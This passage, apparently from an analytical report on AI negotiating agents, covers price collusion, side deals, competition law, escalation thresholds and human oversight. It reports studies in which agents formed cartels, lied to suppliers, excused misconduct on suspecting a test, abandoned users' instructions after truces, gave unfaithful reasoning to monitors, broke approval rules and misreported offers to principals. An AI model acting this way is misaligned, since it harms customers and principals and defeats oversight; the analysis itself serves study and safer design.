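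The September result is the most encouraging. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. All three models still lied to suppliers, so the change did not extend to honesty in general. The result also comes from only four games, and behaviour had moved in both directions earlier that year. A firm that has tested one version of a model for collusion should therefore test the next.

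The models often recognised that they were in a simulation, and some used this to excuse price fixing. They might behave better with real customers, but a model that suspects a test could also behave better in the test than in real business. The simulation could therefore overstate or understate misconduct.

### Side deals across the table

Jean Tirole set out the theory of side deals in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, a principal relies on a supervisor to report how productive a worker could be. A worker who benefits when this information is hidden can pay the supervisor not to report it. To prevent this deal, the principal must reward the supervisor for an honest report by at least as much as the worker would offer.

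Suppose the agent selling the first bicycle, the one with a $400 limit, discovers that the buyer would readily pay $570. If the agent settles at $510 instead, the buyer saves $60 and could secretly pay the agent up to that amount. To remove the temptation, the agent's commission would have to be $60 higher at $570 than at $510, which would leave the seller no gain from the higher price. If half of any secret payment is spent on hiding it, a $30 difference is enough. Making side payments difficult is therefore usually cheaper for the principal than offering a commission large enough to compete with them.

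With a software agent, the $60 could go to its provider, as in the marketplace that favoured dealers. Agents could also trade favours. If two providers' agents meet thousands of times, one could concede on Ana's bicycle in return for a later concession to another of its provider's clients, and the arrangement would hold for the same reason a cartel does. The agents would have to remember past deals across clients. Even without any payment, if developers train both agents to close deals, both score well by taking the first acceptable terms, which can hurt both principals in a bargain over several issues.

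The pricing experiments by Anthropic and Andon Labs examined cartels among sellers, so they provide no direct evidence that a buyer's agent and a seller's agent will make side deals. *Institutional AI* mentions work by Affonso (2026) on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform and its sellers independently learn strategies that exploit the biases of shopping agents. This also differs from a side deal, because the buyer's agent is exploited and does not take part in the collusion.

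Another experiment in Anthropic's study comes closer to collusion. Three copies of a model each had orders to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours per run. The agents often sabotaged each other, but with Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In several of those runs, the agents agreed to a speed contest between the languages, and the losers then abandoned their own users' instructions.

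The losing agents treated a bargain among themselves as a reason to stop pursuing what their principals had asked for. Nobody received a bribe, and a truce may have been sensible, since the three orders could not all succeed. In many runs of the wider experiment, the agents also asked a human to step in. The result makes side deals plausible, but it doesn't establish how often they would happen in a sale.

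### When the agents are copies

Agents running on the same model can behave more alike than people usually do. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch of a shared software project the same name. In another, the company asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program.

Suppose a thousand people ask the same model to sell a used bicycle and give it similar instructions. If most of the agents open at $579 and lower their price at the same pace, a buyer gains little from shopping around. The sellers have made no agreement and may not know about each other.

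Sellers whose agents settle on the same terms do not necessarily get high prices. If the model they share tends to concede quickly, buyers get a bargain from all of them. Similarity can also break cooperation. Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The agents all settled on one strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which ruined their scores.

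*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies of algorithmic collusion use identical or nearly identical agents, while real firms differ in their models, prompts, data and how often they update prices. These studies may therefore exaggerate how easily cartels form. However, differences between agents do not always prevent collusion, since the Arena's cartels included models from different companies.

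### Why each deal looks normal

Escalating deals based on price works badly against a cartel because a cartel makes the seller's deals look better. Suppose a bicycle shop's agent needs the owner's approval for any sale below $550. If competition with another shop has pushed the price down to $430, the agent has to ask every time. If the two shops' agents then agree to charge $600, the escalations stop and profits rise, so the owner has no reason to investigate.

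When sellers' agents collude on price, the buyer pays more but sees no sign of it. If the buyer's agent is authorized to spend $620 and both shops quote $600, the matching quotes look like the market price. Similarly, a seller who loses $60 to a side deal between agents sees only an ordinary sale at $510.

Detecting collusion therefore requires comparing many deals, usually across several firms. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that interactions between agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. A marketplace or a competition authority can see many sellers' prices and check whether they stay high when costs fall, and whether one seller's discount sets off a brief price war before prices return to the old level. Identical prices alone prove little, so the investigator also needs to know the sellers'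 costs.

Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations, inferring which had adopted pricing software from sudden changes in how they set prices. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. That pattern is hard to explain if the software merely helps a station respond to demand, because a single adopter should then have gained too.

An authority could also use Calvano's method to test agents before they reach the market, forcing one agent to cut its price and watching how the others respond. This requires access to the agents and a realistic simulation, but it doesn't depend on finding an incriminating message.

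Reading an agent's messages would expose price floors like the ones Anthropic's agents agreed on. Reading its written reasoning is less reliable. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models in simulated markets with two and three sellers. They measured separately whether each model's reasoning honestly stated its intentions and whether it accurately described what drove its prices. The most collusive model openly stated that it meant to cooperate but misdescribed how it set its prices. The model whose reasoning best matched its pricing still charged more than the competitive level. Lee and Park conclude that monitoring the reasoning can't be the only safeguard. It could still help, since a monitor could have caught the model that stated its intention to cooperate.

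### What competition law prohibits

In most places, the legality of coordination between competitors depends on whether they agreed to it. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and price fixing is punishable by up to ten years in prison. Firms may still watch and follow each other's public prices, as long as each decides independently. European Union law also covers "concerted practices", a form of coordination that falls short of an agreement, but it too allows a firm to adapt intelligently to what its competitors do.

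The law would therefore probably treat the two versions of Anthropic's pricing game differently. Agents that settle on a price floor in a private channel are doing what human cartels do. Matching prices through a public board might cost customers just as much, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove an agreement without further evidence of contact.

Using software to carry out a human agreement is no defence to price-fixing. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with other sellers under an agreement they carried out with pricing algorithms. The law is less settled when agents reach an agreement that no human asked for or knew about. The contract statutes described earlier treat an electronic agent as its user's tool, which suggests that a firm could be responsible for what its agent agreed. But those statutes concern contracts, and criminal liability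 usually requires proof of a person's intent.

Two competitors that share an agent can also coordinate through it without contacting each other. Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the US Federal Trade Commission, suggested in 2017 replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob may not collect confidential pricing plans from every shop in town and tell each one what to charge, neither may a program.

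US cases since then have depended largely on how the shared software uses competitors' data. In 2024, the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that landlords gave it confidential information that it used to set their competitors' rents. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would bar the software from using competitors' private data to recommend rents and would let RealPage train its models on such data only if it was at least a year old. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), by contrast, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. Each hotel had licensed it independently, and the plaintiffs did not allege that it passed one hotel's confidential information to another. Two shops that hire the same negotiating agent are therefore not automatically in a cartel, but they should find out whether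 the provider uses what it learns from one when bargaining for the other.

A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing others to adopt the prices such an algorithm recommends. The term covers any pricing algorithm that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. "Commercial term" could include delivery dates and warranties.

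Two European judgments from 2016 are closer to delegated bargaining. In one, *VM Remonts*, an outside contractor preparing a Latvian company's bid for a food contract also used its figures to prepare two competitors' bids. The EU's Court of Justice held that a firm is liable for such a contractor's conduct if it directed the contractor, if it knew of the plan and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and accepted the risk. Now that Andon Labs has published its results, a firm that gives a profit target and an open email channel to a model with a record of forming cartels may find it hard to argue that collusion was unforeseeable.

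In *Eturas*, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent the agencies using it a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts. The court held that agencies which knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they publicly distanced themselves from it, reported it to the authorities or offered other evidence against the presumption, such as proof that they systematically gave larger discounts. An agent that receives a proposal to fix prices should therefore refuse in writing and tell its principal rather than ignore the proposal, even if every price it has agreed so far is well above the auto-accept threshold.

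## When the agent should ask

A proposal to fix prices is an easy case, because the principal needs to hear about it almost regardless of the consequences of interrupting. Most decisions are less clear. Asking takes up the principal's time and may lose the deal, but an agent that never asks will sometimes agree to things its principal would have refused.

Suppose a buyer makes a final offer of $470 for the bicycle. The agent is inclined to accept, but the seller may have a neighbour who would pay $510 and may not have told the agent. If the neighbour exists, accepting $470 costs the seller $40. Reading and answering a message costs the seller about $6 in time and annoyance.

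Let *p* be the chance that the principal would decide differently from the agent, *L* the loss that this different decision would avoid, and *c* the cost of asking. Accepting without asking loses *pL* on average, and asking costs *c*. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

*pL* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*L*.

Asking costs $6 and can prevent a $40 loss, so it breaks even when the chance of such a neighbour is 6/40, or 15%. At a 10% chance, asking saves $4 on average, which is less than it costs, but at 25% it saves $10 and is worth doing.

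The agent doesn't need to ask about a large sale that the principal would certainly approve, but even a small chance of a large loss can justify asking. In the earlier case where a similar bicycle had sold to a collector for $2,000, accepting $510 could cost the seller $1,490. Asking costs $6, so it is justified if the chance of that loss is above 0.4%, even though the offer clears the auto-accept threshold.

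The calculation assumes that the principal gives the right answer. If a busy seller would remember the neighbour only three times in four, a question avoids an average loss of $30 instead of $40, and the break-even chance rises to 20%. The break-even chance falls if one answer settles many decisions. If a shop's agent would otherwise repeat the same $40 mistake in 20 sales, it is 0.75%. Agents should therefore be more willing to ask general questions, such as what a day's delay costs, than questions about a single offer.

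### Delays, deadlines and final commitments

The agent can also refuse the $470 offer. If there is no neighbour, refusing costs the seller $70, the difference between the offer and the $400 limit. When asking takes no time, the agent should accept if the chance of a neighbour is below 15%, refuse if it is above 91%, and ask if it is in between.

Waiting for an answer adds to the cost of asking because the buyer may leave before the seller replies. If the chance of this is *q*, asking costs 6 + 70*q*(1 − *p*) dollars on average. The factor (1 − *p*) appears because losing this buyer does no harm if the neighbour will pay more. The table shows the best choice for different values of *p*.

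| Chance that the buyer leaves | Accept if *p* is | Ask if *p* is | Refuse if *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | below 15% | 15% to 91% | above 91% |
| 10% | below 28% | 28% to 90% | above 90% |
| 50% | below 55% | 55% to 83% | above 83% |
| 80% | below 64% | never | above 64% |

The last row might describe an offer that expires in ten minutes while the seller is probably asleep. Asking then has almost the same effect as refusing, and it also costs $6.

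These figures help a principal write a mandate, but they don't entitle the agent to ignore one. An agent with orders to ask about anything below $500 has to let the $470 offer lapse if it can't reach the seller, even if the figures favor accepting it. A seller who doesn't want to lose such offers can give the agent instructions in advance, for example to accept anything above $450 if an hour passes without a reply.

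An agent can ask less often when the principal can undo the commitment. If the seller could cancel the sale until the evening for a $10 fee, a wrong acceptance would cost $10, so a $6 question would be worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake were above 60%. If a firm's agent is about to sign a supply contract that the firm can't leave, and a mistake would cost $4,000, the same question is worthwhile at any chance above 0.15%. An agent can also make a commitment reversible by accepting "subject to the owner's confirmation", although the buyer may then keep looking at other bicycles.

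### The value of an answer

The same rule appears in a 1970 paper on pattern recognition, in which C. K. Chow studied when a machine that classifies things, such as printed characters, should decline to decide. Chow's machine makes its best guess unless the chance that the guess is wrong exceeds a threshold. If a correct guess carries no penalty, the threshold is the penalty for declining divided by the penalty for an error, the same ratio as *c*/*L*. Lowering the threshold reduces errors but leaves more cases for a person to handle.

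Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied similar reasoning to software assistants in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example, LookOut, read incoming email and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing if that chance was below one threshold, went ahead if it was above a higher one, and asked the user if it was in between. Horvitz also considered how disruptive a question would be at a given moment, so the same question might be worth asking at lunch but not during a presentation.

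A negotiating agent has the further difficulty that the counterparty may refuse. Learning exactly how much a principal likes a deal is of little use if the other side would never agree to it. Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, take this into account. In slightly simplified notation, their value of a question *q* is

EVOI(*q*) = E_*r*[max_π EEU(π | *r*)] − max_π EEU(π).

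Here π is a plan, a sequence of offers to make until the counterparty accepts one, and *r* is the principal's answer. EEU is the average value of a plan, given the agent's uncertainty about what the counterparty will accept and what the principal wants. The first term is the value of the best plan after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The second is the value of the best plan without asking. The agent should ask if the difference exceeds the cost of asking.

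Their example is an agent that trades energy with a neighbour on behalf of Alice. It can offer some of her battery's capacity now, or some energy in 15 minutes. Suppose the first deal is worth 0.7 to her on a scale from 0 to 1. The second could be worth anything from 0.5 to 1, with an average of 0.75. Suppose also that the neighbour would accept either deal with a probability of 80%. Without asking, the agent should offer the second deal and fall back on the first, which is worth

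0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.712.

The agent could ask Alice whether the second deal is worth more than 0.75 to her. If she says yes, its average value rises to 0.875, and the same plan is worth 0.812. If she says no, its average value falls to 0.625, so the agent should offer the first deal first, and that plan is worth 0.660. The two answers are equally likely, so asking yields 0.736 on average, which makes the question worth 0.024. If the full scale represented $200, the question would be worth $4.80, not quite enough to justify asking it if it costs $6.

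If the first deal were worth only 0.6, asking would have no value, because the agent would choose the second deal whatever the answer. Even after a "no", the second deal would average 0.625.

Baarslag and Kaisers tested this method in three scenarios from the 2012 ANAC competition, with ten rounds of offers in each. They compared it with an agent that asked whichever question would best halve its uncertainty, whether or not the answer mattered for the negotiation. The agent that calculated the value of its questions did better at every per-question penalty they tested. It also beat an agent that asked nothing, as long as that penalty was less than 6% of the best attainable result. The simulated users always told the truth, though, and the opponents only accepted or rejected the agent's offers.

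The method considers one question at a time, because working out the best series of questions quickly becomes intractable. An agent can partly make up for this by learning more from each answer. In *Automated Negotiation with Gaussian Process-based Utility Models*, Leahu, Kaisers and Baarslag use a statistical model that lets the agent use an answer about one deal to update its estimates for similar ones.

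### A threshold for a biased agent

A principal who doesn't want the agent to weigh every offer this way can do the calculation once and set an auto-accept threshold. Suppose that, as far as the agent knows, the seller is equally likely to get any amount from $400 to $500 elsewhere this week. Accepting an offer of *x* dollars in that range then costs the seller (500 − *x*)²/200 on average, which equals the $6 cost of a question when *x* is about 465. The threshold should therefore be $465. If it were $500, the agent would ask about many offers that the seller would approve anyway. If a question cost only $1, the threshold would rise to $486.

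This works if the agent shares the seller's goals and lacks only information. But many of the agents in earlier sections conceded too much, and a seller can't let such an agent decide when a low price is justified. The economist Bengt Holmström studied the general problem in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984), where an agent knows more than its principal but consistently wants to go further in one direction than the principal does. The principal can't pay the agent to behave differently, so it can only choose which decisions to allow.

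*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) sets out the standard version. The best decision for the principal is a number *s* that only the agent observes. It is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent prefers *s* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual decision and the one it prefers. Holmström showed that the principal should let the agent choose any number up to a cap.

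For a cap of *k*, the agent would like to exceed it whenever *s* is above *k* − *b*, and then settles for *k*. In those cases *s* averages (1 + *k* − *b*)/2. As Ball and Gao (2023) explain in *Benefiting from Bias*, the best cap is the decision the principal would choose knowing only that *s* is in that upper range. Setting *k* equal to the average gives

*k* = (1 + *k* − *b*)/2, so *k* = 1 − *b*.

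In the bicycle sale, the agent chooses a discount from $600, on a scale where 0 is no discount and 1 is $200 off. The right discount depends on what the agent has learned, such as how keen the buyer is. If the agent always wants a discount $40 larger than the seller would, *b* is 0.2 and the best cap is 0.8, or $160 off, so the agent shouldn't be free to sell below $440, even though the seller would sometimes want to go down to $400. If the bias were $80, the floor would be $480.

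At a bias of $100 the floor reaches $500, the price the seller would pick without knowing anything about the buyer. The agent would sell at $500 every time, so the seller would gain nothing from its knowledge. Ball and Gao note that in this setting delegation benefits the principal only when *b* is below one half.

However, a threshold does little to correct the bias. With the floor at $440, the agent still sells at its own price in 60% of cases, and each of those sales is $40 too low. The root-mean-square error in the price is about $34, compared with $37 if the only floor is the $400 limit. Halving the agent's bias to $20 and resetting the floor would cut the error to about $19. A seller whose agent concedes too much should look for a better agent before fine-tuning the threshold.

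Holmström's principal also can't be consulted, so everything beyond the cap is forbidden. A seller who can answer a question at a cost of $6 can instead have the agent ask about lower offers, and so can set the auto-accept threshold above $440 without losing the low-priced sales worth making. The threshold should also account for which way the agent errs. An agent that holds out too long, like the trained calendar agent that booked fewer meetings, should have to ask before it refuses a good offer.

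A simple floor isn't always the best restriction. Jia (2026) gives a counterexample in *Random Cap*, adapted here to the bicycle. Suppose the right price is either $520 or $420, with equal probability, and the agent always wants to sell for $20 less. With a floor of $420, it sells for $500 when the right price is $520. If the seller allows only $520 and $420, the agent picks the right price, because it is always the closer of the two to the price the agent wants. Anesi and Seidmann found more generally that the principal often does better by also forbidding some decisions in the middle when there are only a few possible situations. A firm with three standard kinds of customer might therefore allow its agent three specific discounts instead of setting a maximum.

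Ball and Gao add another reason to forbid a decision in the middle. If learning the facts takes effort, the agent may skip the work and settle for whatever seems best on average. Ruling out that safe choice leaves an uninformed agent worse off, which encourages it to investigate. This works only if the agent dislikes both effort and bad decisions, which may not describe a language model well. More simply, a principal can require the software to look up recent sale prices before it allows an acceptance.

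The principal may also not know how biased the agent is. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, shows that a principal who is sufficiently averse to large errors should then set the same cap for every agent. A less cautious principal can gain by offering a menu of restrictions and letting the agent's choice reveal its bias. A firm can measure a software agent's bias by running it against test buyers whose limits the firm knows, and should repeat the test whenever it changes models.

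### What should trigger a question

A price threshold is only one way to decide which matters go back to the principal.

| Trigger | Example | What can check it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price band | An offer below $500 | Software | Bad terms, or a collector's bicycle at an ordinary price |
| Total spend | Purchases above $1,000 in a week | Software | Waste within the total |
| Novelty | The first sale to a dealer | Software for simple facts, otherwise the agent | A familiar kind of deal with an unusual catch |
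| Irreversibility | Sending an identity document | Software with a list of actions | Promises made in conversation |
| The agent's uncertainty | Not knowing whether the seller takes cheques | The agent | Confident mistakes |
| Signs of manipulation | A message that claims to come from the seller | The agent or a separate filter | Manipulation that succeeds |

The first two triggers cover different risks. A buyer's agent that may spend up to $50 without asking could make 200 purchases of $40 and spend $8,000. A limit on the running total would stop it. Neither trigger catches the sale of a valuable bicycle for $510, because the danger comes from a fact in the conversation, not from the amount.

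A firm can list some irreversible actions, such as signing a contract, sending money or sharing a confidential document, and require the agent to get approval before taking them. But an agent can also make a promise in an ordinary message, such as "we will deliver on Friday", and software that checks only for formal acceptance would not detect it.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes settings that resemble the three parts of the bicycle mandate. For each kind of action, users of the Claude apps can choose to always allow it, require approval or block it. For longer tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, they can review and edit the agent's whole plan before it starts. A principal could similarly approve a negotiating plan, including the opening price, the pace of concessions and what to offer in return for a quick pickup. The agent would then ask one question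 instead of many, and would ask it before the buyer is waiting.

Anthropic calls the instructions and guardrails around a model its "harness" and gives the example of a harness that tells Claude to flag any expense over a hundred dollars. The effect of such a rule depends on how the developer implements it. If it is a sentence in the prompt, the model has to recognize that it applies and then follow it. If ordinary software checks the amount and holds back the payment, enforcement doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Reid and colleagues also place approval checkpoints in the harness. Liu's models, which had ask-first rules only in the prompt, sometimes broke them. A software guard almost entirely prevented this in the one model Liu tried it on.

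The agent still needs judgement to handle risks that nobody thought to put in code. Anthropic trains Claude for this by placing it in ambiguous situations and rewarding it for pausing instead of assuming. The company reports that Claude checks in with users roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. But an agent could ask more often and still miss the question that mattered, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no rigorous standard way to compare how reliably agents report their uncertainty.

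An agent that relies on its own judgement to decide when to ask won't ask if it fails to detect its own error. Reid and colleagues note that language-model agents frequently misstate their confidence. Suppose an agent estimates a 5% chance that the seller would refuse $470, when the true chance is 30%. Under the 15% rule, the agent doesn't ask, and the seller loses $12 on average to save the $6 that asking would cost. The agent that bought its owner a second identical snowboard also had no reason to doubt its decision.

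A developer can get a second estimate by running the model ten times on the same offer. If seven runs accept and three refuse, the agent should probably ask its principal. This method detects disagreement between runs, but not a mistake that all ten share. For example, if the brief never mentions the neighbour with $510, every run may accept the offer.

Similarly, a hidden instruction that manipulates an agent into accepting an offer may also convince it that it already has approval. The forged board documents in the newsroom shop left neither agent with a reason to call a human. A separate check needs a different source of information, for example confirming an instruction through the seller's own phone.

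Agents also need to ask accurately. Liu counted how often agents asked the principal to approve an amount that the counterparty hadn't actually offered. This happened in up to 7% of episodes for 16 of the 17 models and in 27% for gpt-oss-20b. Some of these were requests to approve a counteroffer, which may be harmless. But if a buyer offers $450 and the agent reports the offer as $480, a seller who approves it has not really made the decision. Software can prevent this by copying the offer from the record into the question.

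A sensible arrangement is to let the agent add to the questions that code requires it to ask, but never skip any of them. Code would require the seller's approval for low prices, high totals and a list of irreversible actions. The agent could also ask about anything else that looked odd, such as a buyer who mentions collectors. If the agent's judgement failed, the coded limits would still protect the seller.

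### Payment mandates

Payment systems can enforce some of these limits outside the agent. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for purchases made by agents, with more than 60 other organisations, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. Its central element is the mandate, a cryptographically signed record of what the user authorised. The signature allows any later change to the record to be detected.

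Under AP2, if the user was present, the agent assembled a purchase and the user approved the exact items and price by signing a "cart mandate", so the agent escalated every purchase. If the user was absent, they signed an "intent mandate" beforehand with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline, and the agent could complete any purchase that met them. A further record showed the bank and the card network that an agent was involved and whether the user had been present.

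Suppose a buyer authorises an agent to buy a used bicycle for at most $600 by Friday. With this mandate, a payment company can reject a charge of $620 even if someone has tricked the agent into agreeing to it. The signed record also helps settle who is responsible if the buyer later denies authorising the purchase. Stripe and OpenAI introduced a related safeguard in the same month, a payment token that works only for a particular seller and up to a set amount.

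Such limits suit purchases at listed prices better than bargaining. A charge of $600 satisfies the mandate even if a competent agent would have paid $450, and conditions on price and date don't cover a warranty that the agent gave away while bargaining. The agreement may also bind the buyer before any money moves, and blocking the payment would then put the buyer in breach. A firm should therefore check the agent's authority when the agent accepts a deal, as well as when it pays.

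A mandate can also reveal the limit it enforces. If the seller's agent can read the signed authorisation for $600, it has no reason to accept less. Zhu's buyers who disclosed their budgets had the same problem. It would be safer for the payment company to keep the amount private and tell the seller only whether a particular price is allowed.

### How asking changes the bargaining

Asking the principal a question takes time and occasionally loses a buyer. It can also change what the other side is willing to offer.

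Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict, argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a negotiator can gain by having less freedom. One of his examples was an agent whose instructions are hard to change and visible to the other side. If the bicycle agent can't sell below $500, and the seller is out of reach until Monday, a buyer who needs the bicycle by Friday has to pay $500 or go without. An agent with full authority would find it harder to refuse $470, because the buyer would know it could accept.

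An agent's limited authority stops being an advantage if the seller is easy to reach, because a buyer who hears "I can't go below $500 without asking" can reply "then ask". Quick, easy contact with the seller makes escalation worthwhile, but it also weakens the agent's commitment. The advantage depends on the buyer believing the restriction too, and a faithful agent can't invent one, because that would be a false claim of fact.

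If both sides use this tactic, they may lose the deal. Suppose the seller's agent can't go below $520, the buyer's agent can't go above $480, and neither can reach its principal. The agents will fail to agree, even though the seller would take $400 and the buyer would pay $600.

Pausing to ask can also give away information. An agent might accept or refuse within two seconds when it can decide alone, but take an hour when it needs approval. A buyer who offers $470 and waits an hour learns that the offer is probably in the range where the agent has to ask. An immediate refusal of $390 would suggest that this price is below the limit. If the buyer knows that the limit is between $300 and $500, and halves the range with each offer, four offers narrow it to a range $12.50 wide.

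The agent in the opening example avoided a pause by countering a $420 offer at once, since it needed approval only to accept. It could also ask the seller in the background while continuing to haggle, or answer every offer after a similar delay. The counterparty in Liu's benchmark doesn't react to whether the agent asked, so the benchmark doesn't measure what a real counterparty could learn from a pause.

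The auto-accept threshold needs protection as well. A buyer who would pay $600 but knows that the agent accepts $500 without asking has no reason to offer more than $500. The agent may accept immediately, and the seller sees a sale that met the target. Liu's models stated the threshold to the counterparty in up to 20% of episodes, depending on the model, and the counterparty took advantage of it. Liu didn't count this as a breach of confidentiality, because stating the threshold sounds more like making an opening demand than revealing a secret, but it could cost the seller in this example up to $100.

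Regular counterparties can learn a threshold without being told. A supplier who notices that orders under $5,000 go through at once can split a $12,000 order into three of $4,000. A running total for each supplier would catch this. For single sales, the principal can tell the agent to keep haggling above the threshold when the buyer seems willing to pay more.

The principal could also vary the threshold at random. Jia found that when a principal knows the average of the agent's private information but not its distribution, a random cap guarantees a better result than any fixed cap. Jia's model has no counterparty, but a random threshold would also make it harder for one to aim just inside the limit. If the threshold for each sale were equally likely to be $500 or $540, a buyer who always offered $500 would trigger a question to the seller half the time. The agent would have to keep each sale's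 threshold secret, and the seller would have to answer more questions.

A counterparty that wants to keep the principal out can also make asking look risky. An offer that expires in ten minutes may put the agent in the last row of the earlier table, where asking is never worthwhile. But the buyer may have invented the deadline. If the agent believes that one in four such deadlines is real, the chance of losing the buyer by asking falls from 80% to 20%, and asking is worthwhile if the chance of a better-paying neighbour exceeds 37%.

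False deadlines had almost no effect on Liu's agents, but those agents could get an answer within a single turn, so the deadlines gave them little reason to decide without asking. An agent that has to wait until morning for a reply is under much more pressure to do so.

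## What humans see when little is escalated

Suppose a firm's agent closed 1,000 sales last month and asked the manager about ten of them, an escalation rate of 1%. The manager saw nothing alarming in those ten and now assumes that the other 990 went well, reasoning that the agent would have recognised a bad deal before making it and asked about it.

### Whether an agent that doesn't ask has done well

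The evidence is weakest for the claim that the agent recognises a bad deal. In Microsoft's marketplace test, three of the four models mostly took the steps a reasonable buyer would take and still paid close to their limits, so they had no obvious reason to ask for help. Claude checks in more often on complex tasks, which suggests that it notices difficulty, but a bad deal can be easy to make, since accepting $505 from the first buyer takes one message. Anthropic says that getting agents to pursue the right goals in the way users would want is one of the harder unsolved problems in building them.

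The table shows three firms whose managers all receive ten questions. It assumes for simplicity that the agent asks only about bad deals.

| Bad deals in 1,000 | Share the agent asks about | Questions | Bad deals nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| 50 | 20% | 10 | 40 |
| 200 | 5% | 10 | 190 |

The ten questions don't tell a manager which of these firms is theirs.

An agent can also fail to ask when its instructions plainly require it. Liu's models took an unauthorised step in about 12% of episodes, although the mandate said what needed approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, describes an interviewee who refused several of an agent's requests. The agent kept trying other approaches, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended boundary. A seller who rejects $470 might find that the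 agent has sold for $500 and promised free delivery and a new lock. The price meets the threshold, but the extras leave the seller no better off, and the escalation count doesn't rise.

It is true that the agent seldom asked, but the manager partly determined that by choosing the auto-accept threshold.

### The case for rare questions

The opposite view is that rare escalation is a normal result of successful delegation. A new employee asks many questions in the first week and few after a year, and this isn't usually a sign of negligence. If a firm has set good limits and settled general matters early, such as whether it takes cheques, its agent should have little left to ask. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users of Claude Code grant it more freedom than new users, who approve everything automatically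 in about 20% of sessions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

Asking users fewer questions can coincide with better results. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most approval prompts in Claude Code with "auto mode", in which separate software checks each action and blocks risky ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, among sessions the company's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product.

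A low escalation rate doesn't show whether an agent is succeeding or failing, because an agent that needs no help and one that doesn't notice its mistakes can ask equally seldom. A manager can trust an experienced employee who seldom asks for help because the manager also sees some of the work. Claude Code's users have software that checks every action, but it looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems, and selling something for slightly too little is none of these.

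### A loss that never reaches a human

Suppose each of the 990 sales that the agent closed alone was $3 below what a competent agent would have got. The firm would have lost $2,970 that month. None of these sales crossed an escalation threshold, and a manager who looked at any one of them would have approved it, because $507 is close to the $510 that was possible. The ten escalated deals may have gone very well. If the manager's answers saved $40 on each, they saved $400 in total, but those ten deals were the only bargaining the manager saw that month.

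Sending every sale to a person wouldn't solve this. At $6 per question, reviewing 990 sales would cost $5,940, twice what the firm lost. The manager would also have to notice a $3 shortfall in each one.

The loss is easier to find in the average. Suppose the prices of similar bicycles vary from buyer to buyer with a standard deviation of $40. The average of 990 sales is then accurate to within about $2.50 either way, so the manager could detect a $3 shortfall by comparing the average with an independent benchmark. The firm's records don't provide one, because they contain only the prices its own agent got. With a benchmark, the manager could find the cause, perhaps an agent that lowers its price too quickly, and correct it once for all later sales. A provider that wanted to favour certain buyers without attracting attention would also have reason to take only $3 per sale.

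### Why reviewers miss rare problems

A firm that does send more deals to a person has to consider how well people find rare problems. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage scans for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the scans contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

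The effect grows as targets become rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If a firm's agent makes one disastrous sale in a thousand, those sales are as rare as the items players usually missed.

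Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found that specialists missed 30% of cancers when they read mammograms during ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

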